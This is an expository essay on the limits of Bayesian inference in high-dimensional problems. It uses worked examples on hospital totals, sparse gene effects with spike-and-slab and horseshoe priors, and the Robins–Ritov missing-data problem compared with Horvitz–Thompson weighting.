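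Ritov and colleagues accept this and prove a strong version of it. If some estimator has error of order 1/√n for every value of the unknowns, then the posterior achieves the same order on a set of values with prior probability 1. They object that in many dimensions such a set can leave out values that nobody would knowingly rule out, such as the two unequal groups of hospitals. The cancellation is real when a physical process generates the unknowns and the prior describes that process, and the posterior is then better than the unbiased estimate. But if the analyst assumed independence for lack of anything better, the narrow posterior for a total depends entirely on the untested assumption that the cancellation occurs.

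### Noise that is not Gaussian

So far the noise has been Gaussian with a known variance. The shape of the noise has little effect on the bias in the hospital example. The average of the Yᵢ² is still about 1.1 for any noise with mean 0 and variance 1, so the N(0, 1) prior still gives about 0.775. But if the noise has a double exponential distribution, which has heavier tails, the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate rises from 0.0155 to 0.023. The posterior with a learned τ² has the same centre as the unbiased estimate, but its width is still the one for Gaussian noise, so its 95% interval covers the truth about 81% of the time.

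An error in the noise variance is worse and affects every method. If the variance is really 1.05, the unbiased estimate and the learned-τ² posterior both centre on 0.15. With one measurement per hospital, the data determine only the sum of the noise variance and the average square, so no prior on τ² can separate them. A second measurement of each hospital would separate them, because the difference between two measurements of the same unknown contains only noise.

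*Gaussian Comparison Theorems for High-Dimensional Posterior Inference* (Zou and Reeves, 2026) gives general conditions under which the shape of the noise stops mattering in large problems. It compares the posterior from a non-Gaussian model with the posterior that the same prior gives in a Gaussian model whose log-likelihood has nearly the same means and covariances. Even when the posteriors don't look Gaussian, the posterior variance and the squared error of the posterior mean, each averaged over the unknowns, approach their values in the Gaussian model as the problem grows, except possibly at points where those values jump.

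Their proof works with the average logarithm of the integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule. They show that this average is nearly the same for the two models. They then add a small adjustable term to each model, chosen so that the derivative of the average is the error or variance of interest. Because the average is a convex function of the added term, its derivative lies between slopes measured on either side. So if the two models' averages are close, their derivatives must be close too.

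The theorems also cover wrong models. The Gaussian counterpart then uses one covariance for the actual noise and another for the noise the analyst assumed. Comparing the counterpart's total squared error with its total posterior variance shows how overconfident the non-Gaussian posterior is, so calculations with Gaussian noise can be informative well beyond the Gaussian case.

However, the result does not directly cover the hospital example. The theorem for exponential families, a broad class of standard models, requires many more measurements than unknowns, with each measurement carrying little information, but each hospital has only one measurement. The theorems also concern errors added up over all the unknowns, and as the spine-weighted sum shows, that total can be a poor guide to the error in one particular summary.

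## A few large effects among many that are zero

A total over 10,000 hospitals can be accurate even when the estimates for single hospitals are poor. In gene studies, researchers usually want the individual effects. They may compare thousands of genes between sick and healthy people, expecting that most are unrelated to the disease. Statisticians call a list of effects sparse when most are zero or nearly zero and a few are large.

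Suppose a study measures 1,000 effects once each, with noise variance 1. Ten of the effects equal 7 and the other 990 are zero, so the average squared effect is 0.49. The analyst gives every effect an independent N(0, 0.49) prior. Estimating the prior variance from the data would give about the same value. The shrinkage factor is 0.49/1.49 = 0.329, so a measurement of 7 gives a posterior mean of 2.3, a posterior standard deviation of 0.57, and a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.4.

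| Effects | Number | Coverage of the 95% intervals | Expected total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to 0 | 990 | 99.9% | 107 |
| Equal to 7 | 10 | practically 0% | 222 |
| All | 1,000 | 98.9% | 329 |

The interval for any one of the ten large effects contains the true value, 7, only if the noise in that measurement exceeds 10.8 standard deviations. Yet the average coverage is above the nominal 95%, because 99% of the effects are zero and their intervals nearly always contain zero.

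Other overall checks look just as good. The posterior variances add up to 329, which is exactly the expected total squared error. That is about a third of the raw measurements' total of 1,000. But for the ten large effects alone, the prior raises the error from 10 to 222.

A Bayesian can reply that this prior was never credible. Under N(0, 0.49), an effect of 7 is ten standard deviations from zero. Under this prior, measurements would also have a standard deviation of 1.22, so ten measurements near 7 would stand out in any histogram. This is a fair defence of careful analysts, but the histogram shows only that the Gaussian shape is wrong. The analyst still has to choose another shape, and the choice of tail matters most for the largest effects.

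### How the tail of the prior determines the shrinkage

For Gaussian noise with variance 1, the peak of the posterior is where the slope of the log-likelihood and the slope of the log prior cancel. If π is the prior density and θ̂ is the peak, then

Y − θ̂ = −(d/dθ) log π(θ), evaluated at θ̂.

The left side is how far the prior pulls the estimate from the measurement. For a Gaussian prior with variance τ², the right side is θ̂/τ², which grows in proportion to the estimate. The Laplace prior has density (λ/2)e^(−λ|θ|), so for a positive estimate the right side is the constant λ. For the Cauchy prior, with density proportional to 1/(1 + θ²), the right side is 2θ̂/(1 + θ̂²), which approaches zero when the estimate is large.

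| Measurement | Pull, Gaussian with variance 0.49 | Pull, Laplace with variance 0.49 | Pull, standard Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 13.4 | 2.0 | 0.10 |

The Gaussian estimate of 2.3 is a compromise that neither the prior nor the measurement supports, since it lies 3.3 prior standard deviations from zero and 4.7 noise standard deviations from the measurement. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) describes such compromises as a general risk of light-tailed distributions and recommends heavy tails to resolve conflicts between the prior and the data.

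Philip Dawid (1973) and Anthony O'Hagan (1979) studied when a conflict between the prior and a measurement leaves the posterior almost unaffected by one of them. The result depends on whether the prior or the noise has the heavier tail. With a Cauchy prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior lies near the measurement, even if the measurement is far from the prior's center. It stays near the prior's center if the prior is Gaussian and the noise is Cauchy, because a large error is then the more probable explanation. If both are Cauchy, the posterior can have one peak near the prior's center and another near the measurement. A heavy-tailed prior therefore keeps large effects from being shrunk heavily only if the analyst is right that the noise rarely produces large measurements.

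### The spike-and-slab and horseshoe priors

In sparse problems, a prior should shrink small effects strongly towards zero and large effects very little. *Bayesian High-dimensional Semi-parametric Inference beyond sub-Gaussian Errors* (Lee, Chae and Lin, 2020) divides the priors that do this into two classes.

The first class contains the spike-and-slab prior. Each effect is exactly zero with probability 1 − α (the spike), and otherwise comes from a continuous distribution (the slab). Castillo and Szabó (2018), in *Spike and slab empirical Bayes sparse credible sets*, give the posterior probability that an effect measured at Y is not zero:

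a(Y) = αg(Y) / [(1 − α)φ(Y) + αg(Y)].

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density, and g is the density of a slab value plus noise. With α = 0.01 and a slab of N(0, 49), which match the example, a measurement of 3 has an 11% probability of coming from a nonzero effect. The probability is 78% for a measurement of 4 and 99.7% for a measurement of 5.

The second class contains continuous priors with a lot of mass near zero. In the horseshoe prior, each effect follows N(0, λᵢ²τ²), where all effects share τ and each λᵢ has a half-Cauchy prior (the positive half of a Cauchy). *Why won't you cheat with me?* (2017) explains why this works with two results. If the prior density of an effect's standard deviation is finite at zero, the effect's prior has a logarithmic spike there. If the standard deviation's prior has a polynomial tail, the effect's prior has the same tail. The half-Cauchy meets both conditions.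 An exponential prior on the standard deviation would also create the spike, but the effects would have nearly Gaussian tails.

The table compares posterior means in the example, with τ = 0.021 for the horseshoe.

| Measurement | Gaussian N(0, 0.49) | Spike-and-slab | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 3.07 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 4.88 | 4.5 |
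| 7 | 2.30 | 6.86 | 6.7 |

The expected total squared error is about 13 under the spike-and-slab prior, compared with 329 under the Gaussian. The horseshoe's intervals cover the ten large effects about 94% of the time.

Even with a spike at zero, a prior whose slab is too narrow shrinks the large effects too much, though the posterior correctly gives them a high probability of being nonzero.

| Slab | Posterior mean at Y = 7 | Coverage of the ten large effects |
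|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 3.5 | about 0.001% |
| Laplace, λ = 1 | 6.0 | 83% |
| Standard Cauchy | 6.7 | 94% |
| N(0, 49) | 6.86 | 95% |

The wide Gaussian slab does best because its variance matches the effects, but it fails if the effects are much larger than expected. Its coverage falls to 71% for an effect of 70 and to about 2% for an effect of 200.

### What the theorems require of the slab

*Needles and Straw in a Haystack* (Castillo and van der Vaart, 2012) proves general results about these tails. It considers n effects, each measured once with noise variance 1, of which s are nonzero. If the analyst knew which ones were nonzero, a total squared error of order s would be possible. Without that knowledge, the smallest worst-case error of any method is about 2s log(n/s), when n and s are large and s is a vanishing fraction of n. In the example, these figures are 10 and 92. The spike-and-slab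 prior's error is below 92 there because effects of 7 are easy to detect, while the worst case involves smaller ones.

A posterior contracts at this rate if it puts nearly all its probability within a squared distance of order s log(n/s) from the truth. Under Castillo and van der Vaart's conditions, the prior probability of having p nonzero effects must fall exponentially as p grows, but the true number s must still get probability of at least e^(−cs log(n/s)) for some constant c. The slab must have mean zero and finite variance, and its log density can change between any two points by at most a constant times one plus their distance. The Laplace distribution and Student's t with more than two degrees of freedom meet these slab conditions, but the Gaussian does not.

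Castillo and van der Vaart also proved that Gaussian slabs fail when effects are large. If the sum of the squared effects grows faster than s log(n/s), almost all of the posterior probability lies farther from the true vector than some fixed fraction of that vector's length. In the example, the sum of squares is 490, far above s log(n/s) = 46. For smaller effects, a Gaussian slab reaches the optimal rate, but so does estimating every effect as zero. They conclude that "Gaussian priors really are problematic". With a larger slab variance, the failure starts at larger effects but still occurs.

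How the analyst sets α also matters. Castillo and Szabó discuss an empirical Bayes version, which sets α to the value that makes the data most probable. With a Cauchy slab, the full posterior still contracts at the optimal rate if s is at least of order log²n. With a Laplace slab, its error is larger for some sparse vectors by a factor of order exp(√log(n/s)). This factor is about 8.5 when 1% of the effects are nonzero, and it grows without limit as they become rarer. The posterior median reaches the optimal rate with either slab, so testing only the point estimate would not reveal the problem.

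### A good peak and a useless posterior

The gap between a point estimate and its posterior is wider still for a Laplace prior without a spike. The peak of that posterior is the estimate given by the LASSO, a regression method that sets many coefficients exactly to zero. With λ close to √(2 log n), its total squared error is at most of order s log n, which is nearly optimal. But Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015), in *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, proved that the full posterior is less accurate. Even if every effect is zero, it puts almost no probability within a distance of order √n/λ of the truth, provided that λ is at least 1 and √n/λ grows without limit.

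With 1,000 effects, all zero, √(2 log n) is 3.72. The posterior peak for each effect is exactly zero unless the measurement exceeds 3.72 in size, so the expected total squared error of the peak is only about 0.02. A typical draw from the posterior has a total squared error of about 140. Given a measurement of zero, the effect's posterior density is proportional to e^(−θ²/2 − 3.72|θ|), which peaks at zero but puts no probability on the exact value zero. The average of θ² under this density is 0.11, and averaging over the noise in the measurements raises it to 0.14 per effect.

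A larger λ would bring the draws closer to zero, but it would also remove real effects. Even at λ = 3.72, the prior pulls a measurement of 7 down to 3.3. The same parameter shrinks both the zeros and the real effects, and no value works well for both. Castillo and colleagues attribute the LASSO's success to the geometry of the posterior's peak and conclude that the posterior itself is useless for expressing uncertainty.

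Giving the zero coefficients their own spike at zero removes the conflict. For linear regression with p possible coefficients, "Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors" uses a prior in which the probability of having k nonzero coefficients falls slightly faster than exponentially in k, with a Laplace slab for the nonzero coefficients. If no small group of columns of explanatory data is too close to linearly dependent, the distance between posterior draws and the true coefficients is of order √(s log p)/‖X‖, where s is the number of truly nonzero coefficients and ‖X‖ is the length of the longest column. If the slab's rate parameter λ is also small enough and every nonzero coefficient is large enough to detect, the posterior settles on the correct set of coefficients and its credible intervals have the right coverage asymptotically.

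### Effects too small to detect

Requiring every effect to be detectable is a strong condition. Suppose the ten large effects were equal to 2 instead of 7, with the same spike-and-slab prior. Noise alone would produce measurements beyond 2 in size for about 45 of the 990 zeros, while only about five of the ten real effects would have measurements that large. The posterior would attribute most of these measurements to noise, and its intervals for the real effects would contain the true value of 2 only 28% of the time.

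Van der Pas, Szabó and van der Vaart (2016), in *Uncertainty quantification for the horseshoe*, proved that the same thing happens with the horseshoe. For a fixed small τ, the boundary is near √(2 log(1/τ)), or 2.8 in the example. Slightly widened intervals cover nearly all effects above it and nearly all those no larger than a multiple of τ. Between these ranges, the probability of coverage goes to zero as τ does, and widening every interval by a fixed factor doesn't prevent this. In one simulated data set with 200 effects, the intervals covered all 190 zeros and all five effects of size 7, but only two of the five effects of size 1.5.

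No other prior can avoid this trade-off entirely. A confidence region for the whole vector that is valid for every possible vector must have a squared diameter of at least order √n. With a million effects, ten of them nonzero, √n is 1,000, while s log(n/s) is 115. A region that shrinks to the smaller size when the effects are sparse must therefore fail to cover some other vectors. Van der Pas and colleagues think it may be reasonable to give up some coverage for shorter intervals. That depends on the purpose of the study. The horseshoe intervals rarely exclude zero when the effect is zero, so they work well for listing discoveries. But an interval close to zero is weak evidence that a gene has no moderate effect.

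*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for sparse generalized linear models* (2026) proves that credible intervals have nominal coverage in a class of models that includes logistic regression. Its conditions include the same restriction, a minimum separation between the nonzero coefficients and zero. The result holds for Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t slabs if the true coefficients are not too large, and Student-t slabs allow much larger ones. A learning rate below 1 makes the intervals wider than necessary in this setting.

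Noise with heavier tails than the model assumes causes a separate error. In simulations from *Robust Bayesian high-dimensional variable selection and inference with the horseshoe family* (2025), intervals from horseshoe priors with a robust noise model covered nonzero coefficients about 95% of the time under heavy-tailed noise. Without the robust noise model, the intervals were wider and their coverage was less accurate.

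### Correcting the posterior for many parallel effects

*A robustified posterior for Bayesian inference* (Liao, Berg and McMurry, 2018) keeps the analyst's prior but restricts the posterior. Any proposed set of effects θᵢ implies noise values Yᵢ − θᵢ. With thousands of effects, those values should look like a large sample from the known noise distribution. The method therefore fixes the noise values at evenly spaced quantiles of that distribution, and the posterior determines only which measurement gets which value.

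In the example with ten effects of 7, the posterior under the N(0, 0.49) prior puts each effect measured at 7 at about 2.3, which implies noise of about 4.7 in all ten large measurements. The largest of 1,000 evenly spaced Gaussian quantiles is 3.09, so the restricted posterior cannot put an effect measured at 7 below 3.9. This is better than 2.3, but the Gaussian prior still pulls the estimates toward zero, away from the true value of 7.

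Liao and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 and 2,000 simulated effects with a standard deviation of 2, drawn from either a Gaussian or a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The table gives the mean squared error for the most extreme effects among 2,000, over 100 repetitions. The mixture prior allows for both Gaussian and Laplace shapes, and the Dirichlet process prior has a flexible shape estimated from the data.

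| Prior | Gaussian truth | Student-t truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.74 | 6.08 |
| Gaussian, robustified | 0.74 | 4.33 |
| Laplace | 1.56 | 1.07 |
| Laplace, robustified | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| Mixture | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| Mixture, robustified | 0.76 | 1.06 |
| Dirichlet process | 0.75 | 1.60 |

The correction works best with a prior that is already flexible. It does little for a Laplace prior when the truth is Gaussian, because a prior with overly heavy tails shrinks too little, which leaves the implied noise values looking normal enough. The differences between the methods were much smaller for the second and third most extreme effects. These simulations show how the method handles wrong tails, but none was sparse, so they don't show how well it finds a few effects among zeros. The correction also relies on knowing the noise distribution, since an error there would set the noise values to the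 wrong quantiles.

### When the effects are not sparse

A sparse prior can fail as badly on many moderate effects as a Gaussian prior does on a few large ones. Suppose the 1,000 effects come from N(0, 1), but the analyst uses the spike-and-slab prior with α = 0.01 and slab N(0, 49). For 91% of the effects, the 95% interval is the single point zero, which never contains the true effect. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1, the intervals would contain the true effect exactly 95% of the time on average. Estimating α from the data raises α only to about 0.05, and nearly three quarters of the intervals are still the single point zero. Estimating the slab's variance as well would solve the problem here, because the spike-and-slab prior with α = 1 and variance 1 is the correct Gaussian.

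The errors are milder with more adaptable priors. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) compares methods for estimating a quantity in many small regions from noisy local surveys. When only a few regions were unusual, the horseshoe's error was 42% of that of the raw estimates, compared with 66% for a standard Gaussian shrinkage method, and its 95% intervals had 97% coverage. When the effects varied smoothly across the map, the horseshoe's coverage fell to 87%, and a method that used information from neighbouring regions was more accurate. When most regions had effects of their own, its coverage was 88%, and the Gaussian method was slightly more accurate.

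The prior on the number of nonzero effects involves a similar choice. *On the Choice of Model Space Priors and Multiplicity Control* (2025) tests several such priors in logistic regression. The prior that most strongly favoured small models was among the best at identifying the nonzero coefficients in sparse settings, where it limited false positives, but the worst in non-sparse settings.

Leaving real effects out of the model can also make a sparse prior look worse than it is. *Continuous-Time Bayesian Networks with Structured Shrinkage Priors for Modelling Multimorbidity Trajectories* (2026) simulates how patients accumulate diseases and reports larger errors in the main effects under every prior when the fitted model omitted real interactions. The errors increased most for the Bayesian LASSO and a variant of the horseshoe, and least for the spike-and-slab and a structured Gaussian prior.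 When the model included unnecessary interactions, the spike-and-slab had the most stable coverage for those interactions.

Even a correct belief in sparsity may not ensure an accurate estimate. Ritov considers an analyst who wants to estimate the effect of one variable on an outcome, after adjusting for many others. The analyst may reasonably believe that a few of the other variables explain the outcome, that a few explain the variable of interest, and that the two sets have no particular connection. Ritov argues that the estimate can still be inaccurate when the sets do not overlap. A different prior can fix this but, like the priors tailored to one weighted sum, it would no longer express the analyst's beliefs.

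## An average over a million groups, most of them never observed

Every hospital and gene in the earlier examples had its own measurement. But a survey that classifies people by age, district, occupation and medical history can have far more groups than respondents, so most groups have no data. The analyst may still want only one number, the average over all the groups.

Suppose there are a million groups of equal size. A treatment succeeds in group j with probability θⱼ, and an analyst gives each θⱼ an independent uniform prior between 0 and 1. The analyst picks 1,000 groups at random, treats one person from each, and records 800 successes. The natural estimate of the average success rate across all the groups is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.013. The posterior for that average has mean 0.5001 and standard deviation 0.0003.

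### Why a thousand outcomes barely move the average

The uniform prior for one group has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. A success raises the mean to 2/3 and a failure lowers it to 1/3. In both cases the variance falls to 1/18. The other 999,000 groups keep their priors, because under independence the outcome in one group carries no information about any other. The posterior mean of the average is therefore

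(999,000 × 1/2 + 800 × 2/3 + 200 × 1/3) / 1,000,000 = 0.5001.

The variances add up to 999,000/12 + 1,000/18, or about 83,300, so the sum of the million rates has a standard deviation of 289. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.00029.

The assumption of independence, as with Gaussian priors, had nearly fixed the average before the researcher treated anyone. The prior for the average had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.00029, and the probability that the average lay outside the range from 0.49 to 0.51 was below 10⁻²⁶⁰. Even 1,000 successes out of 1,000 would have raised the posterior mean only to 0.5002.

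A predictive check would reveal this mistake. Under the prior, the number of successes has mean 500 and standard deviation 16, so the observed 800 is 19 standard deviations too high. The usual fix is to draw each θⱼ from a beta distribution (a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1) with an unknown shared mean ψ, and to give ψ a uniform prior. A person from a newly sampled group then succeeds with probability ψ, however widely the rates vary around it, so the 1,000 outcomes are equivalent to 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ψ. The posterior for ψ has mean 801/1,002 = 0.799 and standard deviation 0.013. The average of the million rates is almost certainly within 0.002 of ψ, so it has practically the same posterior.

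### When some groups are easier to observe

The shared mean works because the researcher sampled every group with the same probability. Robins and Ritov (1997), in *Toward a curse of dimensionality appropriate (CODA) asymptotic theory for semi-parametric models*, studied the case where the chance of observing an outcome varies from group to group. The statistician Larry Wasserman gave the version with a finite number of groups.

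The researcher again picks groups at random, but now records the outcome in group j only with probability cⱼ. The researcher set these probabilities, perhaps to limit the expense of measuring outcomes, and so knows them exactly. Suppose that half the groups have success rate 0.9 and observation probability 0.9, while the other half have success rate 0.1 and observation probability 0.1. The true average success rate is 0.5. A typical sample of 1,000 groups gives the following counts.

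| Groups | Sampled | Outcomes recorded | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.9, chance 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 405 |
| Rate 0.1, chance 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 410 |

The shared-mean prior gives a posterior of 0.82 ± 0.017, so the true average is more than 18 standard deviations away. Collecting more outcomes only narrows the posterior around 0.82, unless the sample covers most of the million groups. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) shows that this estimate tends to the true average plus the covariance between rates and chances, divided by the average chance. Here that is 0.5 + 0.16/0.5 = 0.82. The independent uniform prior would give 0.5001, which is close to the truth only because that prior gives about 0.5 for any data.

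The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool of survey sampling, divides each recorded success by its chance of being recorded:

(405/0.9 + 5/0.1) / 1,000 = 0.5.

A recorded success from a group whose outcomes have a 10% chance of being recorded counts as ten, to make up for the nine or so successes that the researcher missed. The estimator is unbiased whatever the success rates are, because a sampled group contributes 1/cⱼ with probability cⱼθⱼ, which averages to θⱼ. The estimator's standard deviation in this example is 0.027.

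*Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) gives a 95% interval for this estimator that is valid at any sample size and for any success rates, provided that no chance is below a known minimum. This generality makes the interval wide. With a minimum chance of 0.1 and 1,000 sampled groups, it extends 0.43 on either side of the estimate, about eight times as far as the actual standard deviation would require.

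### Why the chances drop out of the likelihood

Let Rᵢ be 1 if the researcher records the outcome Yᵢ from the i-th sampled group and 0 otherwise. The probability of the data is then

∏ cᵢ^Rᵢ (1 − cᵢ)^(1−Rᵢ) × ∏ [θᵢ^Yᵢ (1 − θᵢ)^(1−Yᵢ)]^Rᵢ.

The product on the left contains only known numbers, so it is the same for every possible set of success rates and cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the posterior. If the prior for the rates does not depend on the chances, neither does the posterior.

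This is an instance of the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood function contains all the information in the data about the unknowns. Two experiments with proportional likelihoods should therefore lead to the same conclusions. Bayesian inference with a fixed prior satisfies the principle, but the Horvitz–Thompson estimator violates it. *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’* (Lew, 2015) notes that the principle has long been controversial and defends it against a different family of counterexamples.

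Robins and Ritov proved that the problem goes beyond the shared-mean prior. They showed that an estimator of the average must use the observation chances to be uniformly consistent, meaning that a large enough sample makes its error small whatever the unknown rates are. They also proved that, for clinical trials that assign treatment with varying probabilities, a statistician who ignores those probabilities cannot have 95% intervals that both shrink as trials grow and are guaranteed to cover the truth at least 95% of the time over a career.

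Ritov and colleagues give a short argument for why ignoring the chances fails. A version for groups goes as follows. A fair coin decides whether each group's observation chance is 3/4 or 1/4. Now compare two worlds:

- In world A, every group has success rate 5/8, so the average is 5/8.
- In world B, each group's success rate equals its observation chance, so the average is 1/2.

In both worlds the researcher records half of the outcomes. The probability that a sampled group yields a recorded success is 1/2 × 5/8 = 5/16 in world A. In world B it is the average of (3/4)² and (1/4)², which is also 5/16. If no group appears twice in the sample, someone who ignores the chances sees data with the same distribution in both worlds. Any estimate based on those data is therefore off by at least 1/16 at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. Someone who uses the chances can easily tell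 the worlds apart, because in world B the recorded success rate is 3/4 among the easily observed groups and 1/4 among the rest.

The argument holds only if the success rates vary without any pattern that the analyst could learn from a few groups. If similar groups had similar rates, the analyst could also use the recorded outcomes to estimate the unrecorded ones. Robins and Wasserman reply that such similarity helps little with, say, 100,000 explanatory variables and 1,000 observations. Almost no two people would be similar, so the prior would have to make the rates nearly constant, which would itself cause a large bias.

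### Would anyone believe that the chances are irrelevant?

A Bayesian can avoid the theorem's conclusion by choosing a prior that depends on the observation chances. Statisticians disagree about whether such a prior can express anyone's beliefs. Ritov and colleagues hold that a subjective Bayesian, or believer, must obey the likelihood principle. In their view, a formal Bayesian, or pragmatist, may choose a prior for its performance, but must then use the resulting posterior for every further question.

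They argue that a Bayesian will often have no reason to use the selection chances. Suppose a university uses everything it knows about its students to select some for a survey of academic interests, and a statistician wants only to know how many students are firstborn. The statistician sees the students' records and forms a prior, and learning each student's chance of selection afterwards should not change that prior.

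Robins, Hernán and Wasserman (2014), in *On Bayesian estimation of marginal structural models*, describe a case where the sampling chances are clearly related to the outcomes. A health insurer wants to know what share of its members will have a heart attack next year. Its data come from an epidemiologist who followed 5,000 patients, deliberately oversampling people who seemed at high risk based on 300 risk factors. The insurer hires the world's leading heart expert to analyze the data. The expert already knows more about risk than the epidemiologist, so learning the sampling chances changes none of the expert's beliefs. Other Bayesians could reach the same position by questioning the epidemiologist until they knew everything the epidemiologist knew about risk.

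Robins and colleagues add that the expert can hold independent beliefs in this sense while fully expecting high-risk patients to have high sampling chances. That is correct, but an expert who expects some patients to be at higher risk must give them higher prior means rather than use the shared-mean prior. The posterior then depends on how accurate those means are. The shared-mean prior treats all groups alike, and if it is also independent of the chances, it implies that the correlation between rates and chances across a million groups is zero, give or take 0.001. Few people would assume that about a study designed to oversample high-risk patients, and in the example the correlation is 1. Datta and Polson cite a 2024 argument by Linero that such priors look harmless but in effect assume almost no selection bias.

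An ordinary analyst can therefore express their beliefs more honestly with a prior that depends on the sampling chances than with one that does not. Nobody can question an epidemiologist about every combination of 300 risk factors, but the sampling chances summarize what the epidemiologist thought.

### Priors that use the chances

The economist Christopher Sims answered Wasserman with several Bayesian solutions. In one, which Datta and Polson call a Bayesian sieve, the analyst sorts the groups into bins by their chance of being observed and gives each bin its own unknown success rate. The example needs only two bins. With a uniform prior on each rate, the bins have posterior means 406/452 = 0.898 and 6/52 = 0.115, and the posterior for the overall average is 0.507 ± 0.023, slightly more precise than the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. The sieve also works when success rates follow a complicated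 pattern, because there is no selection bias among groups with the same chance of being observed.

Robins and Wasserman agree that such solutions work but call them "frequentist pursuit", meaning Bayesian analysis designed to reproduce a frequentist answer. They see nothing wrong with it, but ask why anyone would bother when the frequentist estimator is available directly. The label fits Sims's bins less well than some other priors, because the bins express a belief that many analysts would accept, that success rates may differ between groups that are easy to observe and groups that are hard to observe.

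A prior that Ritov and colleagues discuss is harder to defend as a belief. It follows a suggestion from Harmeling and Toussaint (2007), in *Bayesian Estimators for Robins-Ritov's Problem*, who derived likelihood-based estimators very similar to Horvitz–Thompson by extending the model of how the data arise. The prior mean for group j is

pⱼ = e^(t/cⱼ) / (1 + e^(t/cⱼ)),

with a single hyperparameter t that the analyst learns from the data. The likelihood is largest where the recorded values of (Yᵢ − pᵢ)/cᵢ add up to zero. The predicted rates then have the same total as the outcomes when both are weighted by 1/cᵢ, which is the Horvitz–Thompson weighting.

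In the example this happens at t = 0, where every pⱼ is 1/2. The posterior for the overall average is about 0.50 ± 0.04, which is correct. But the estimated average among the easily observed groups is also 0.5, although their true rate is 0.9 and 405 of their 450 recorded outcomes were successes. As Ritov and colleagues point out, this prior fails on other questions, just as the priors tailored to a single weighted sum do.

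Dependent priors have another drawback when the chances are unknown, as they are in most studies without randomization. Some frequentist estimators are doubly robust, meaning they work if either the model for the outcomes or the model for the chances is right. Robins and colleagues explain that a Bayesian with a dependent prior generally loses this protection, because the outcomes influence the estimated chances and an error in one model affects the other.

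*On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022), a blog essay by a Bayesian statistician, proposes keeping the prior and changing how the analyst uses the posterior. It assumes that outcomes are Gaussian with variance 1 and that each group mean has an independent N(0, τ²) prior. The analyst uses the posterior to simulate new surveys under the known observation chances, and derives an estimate in which each group's posterior mean is divided by its observation chance. With one outcome per group, the posterior mean is the outcome times τ²/(τ² + 1), so the estimate is close to Horvitz–Thompson only when τ is large. With τ = 1 it is half of Horvitz–Thompson, although the essay presents the two as equal up to a small correction. The analyst also has two conflicting answers, because the posterior for the group means already implies a distribution for their average.

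The essay is more persuasive about practice. Its author has worked on many surveys with a similar structure without needing this derivation, because it was reasonable in those surveys to model how the groups are related.

### When weighting does worse

Horvitz–Thompson also has serious weaknesses. Robins and Wasserman list three: it can exceed 1 when estimating a probability, it ignores everything about a person except their chance of being observed, and it can be very imprecise. They recommend improved versions, including one that fits a regression for the outcome with 1/cⱼ as one of the explanatory variables.

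The best-known illustration of the imprecision, retold by Datta and Polson, comes from the statistician Debabrata Basu. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one of them. The owner would choose Sambo, who is about average, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on random selection and gives Sambo a 99% chance, with the remaining 1% divided equally among the other 49. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased over repeated draws, but every estimate it can give here is far from the true total. If Sambo is drawn, it estimates the weight of the whole herd as 100/99 of Sambo's. If the largest elephant, Jumbo, is drawn, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

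Datta and Polson also compared the methods in simulations with 1,000 groups, 100 of them sampled. When a group's chance of being observed was unrelated to its success rate, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the shared-mean posterior had a mean squared error of 0.0048, against 0.023 for Horvitz–Thompson. They then made each success rate the average of the group's observation chance and a random number. This biased the shared-mean estimate upwards, by about 0.05 according to their formula, and an estimator that grouped the outcomes by observation chance did best. The shared mean is therefore a good choice only if the analyst has reason to think that success rates and observation chances are unrelated.

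### Bayes as a theory of rational belief

Most statisticians treat Bayesian methods as tools and would switch to another prior or estimator here. The example matters more to people who regard Bayes' rule as the standard for all rational belief. The forum LessWrong, where this view is common, has hosted several long arguments about it.

*The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, a post by a statistician who had held this view, starts from a survey of 100 patients in which 80 have a good outcome. A prior that lets the success rate vary freely with a patient's characteristics leaves the estimated average near 0.5, as with the million groups. The author knows that a shared mean fixes this, but then asks about subgroups. A frequentist can estimate the success rate in any subgroup, however strangely defined, by averaging its patients' outcomes. The author could imagine a prior that does as well for a hundred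 chosen subgroups, but not for every subgroup a scientist might find interesting.

One commenter asked why a Bayesian could not model only the chosen subgroup and ignore everyone else. The author replied that this makes the choice of model arbitrary. A Bayesian who knew a lot about how success depends on patient characteristics would use the data from outside the subgroup, so there must be some principle for when to ignore that data.

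The most detailed defence came from a commenter, So8res, who argued that probability theory describes how a reasoner with unlimited powers of deduction should think. It sets a standard, like the ideal heat engine in thermodynamics, rather than explaining how to build such a reasoner. So8res also disputed the Robins–Ritov example, arguing that if success rates vary without any pattern, we should learn almost nothing about the rest from a few outcomes. In So8res's view, demanding a good estimate for every possible set of rates amounts to preparing for an adversary who hides the failures where they are hardest to observe. Someone who takes that possibility seriously should have a prior in which a group's success rate depends on its chance of being observed.

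Another commenter objected that the problem doesn't require an adversary. Treatment decisions in medicine routinely depend on patients' characteristics, so the same structure comes up constantly in research on cause and effect. The commenter added that Bayesians, too, can want the right answer from a reasonable amount of data. So8res answered that a sensible prior gives at least a small probability to a relationship between rates and chances, so a Bayesian can then learn of it from the data.

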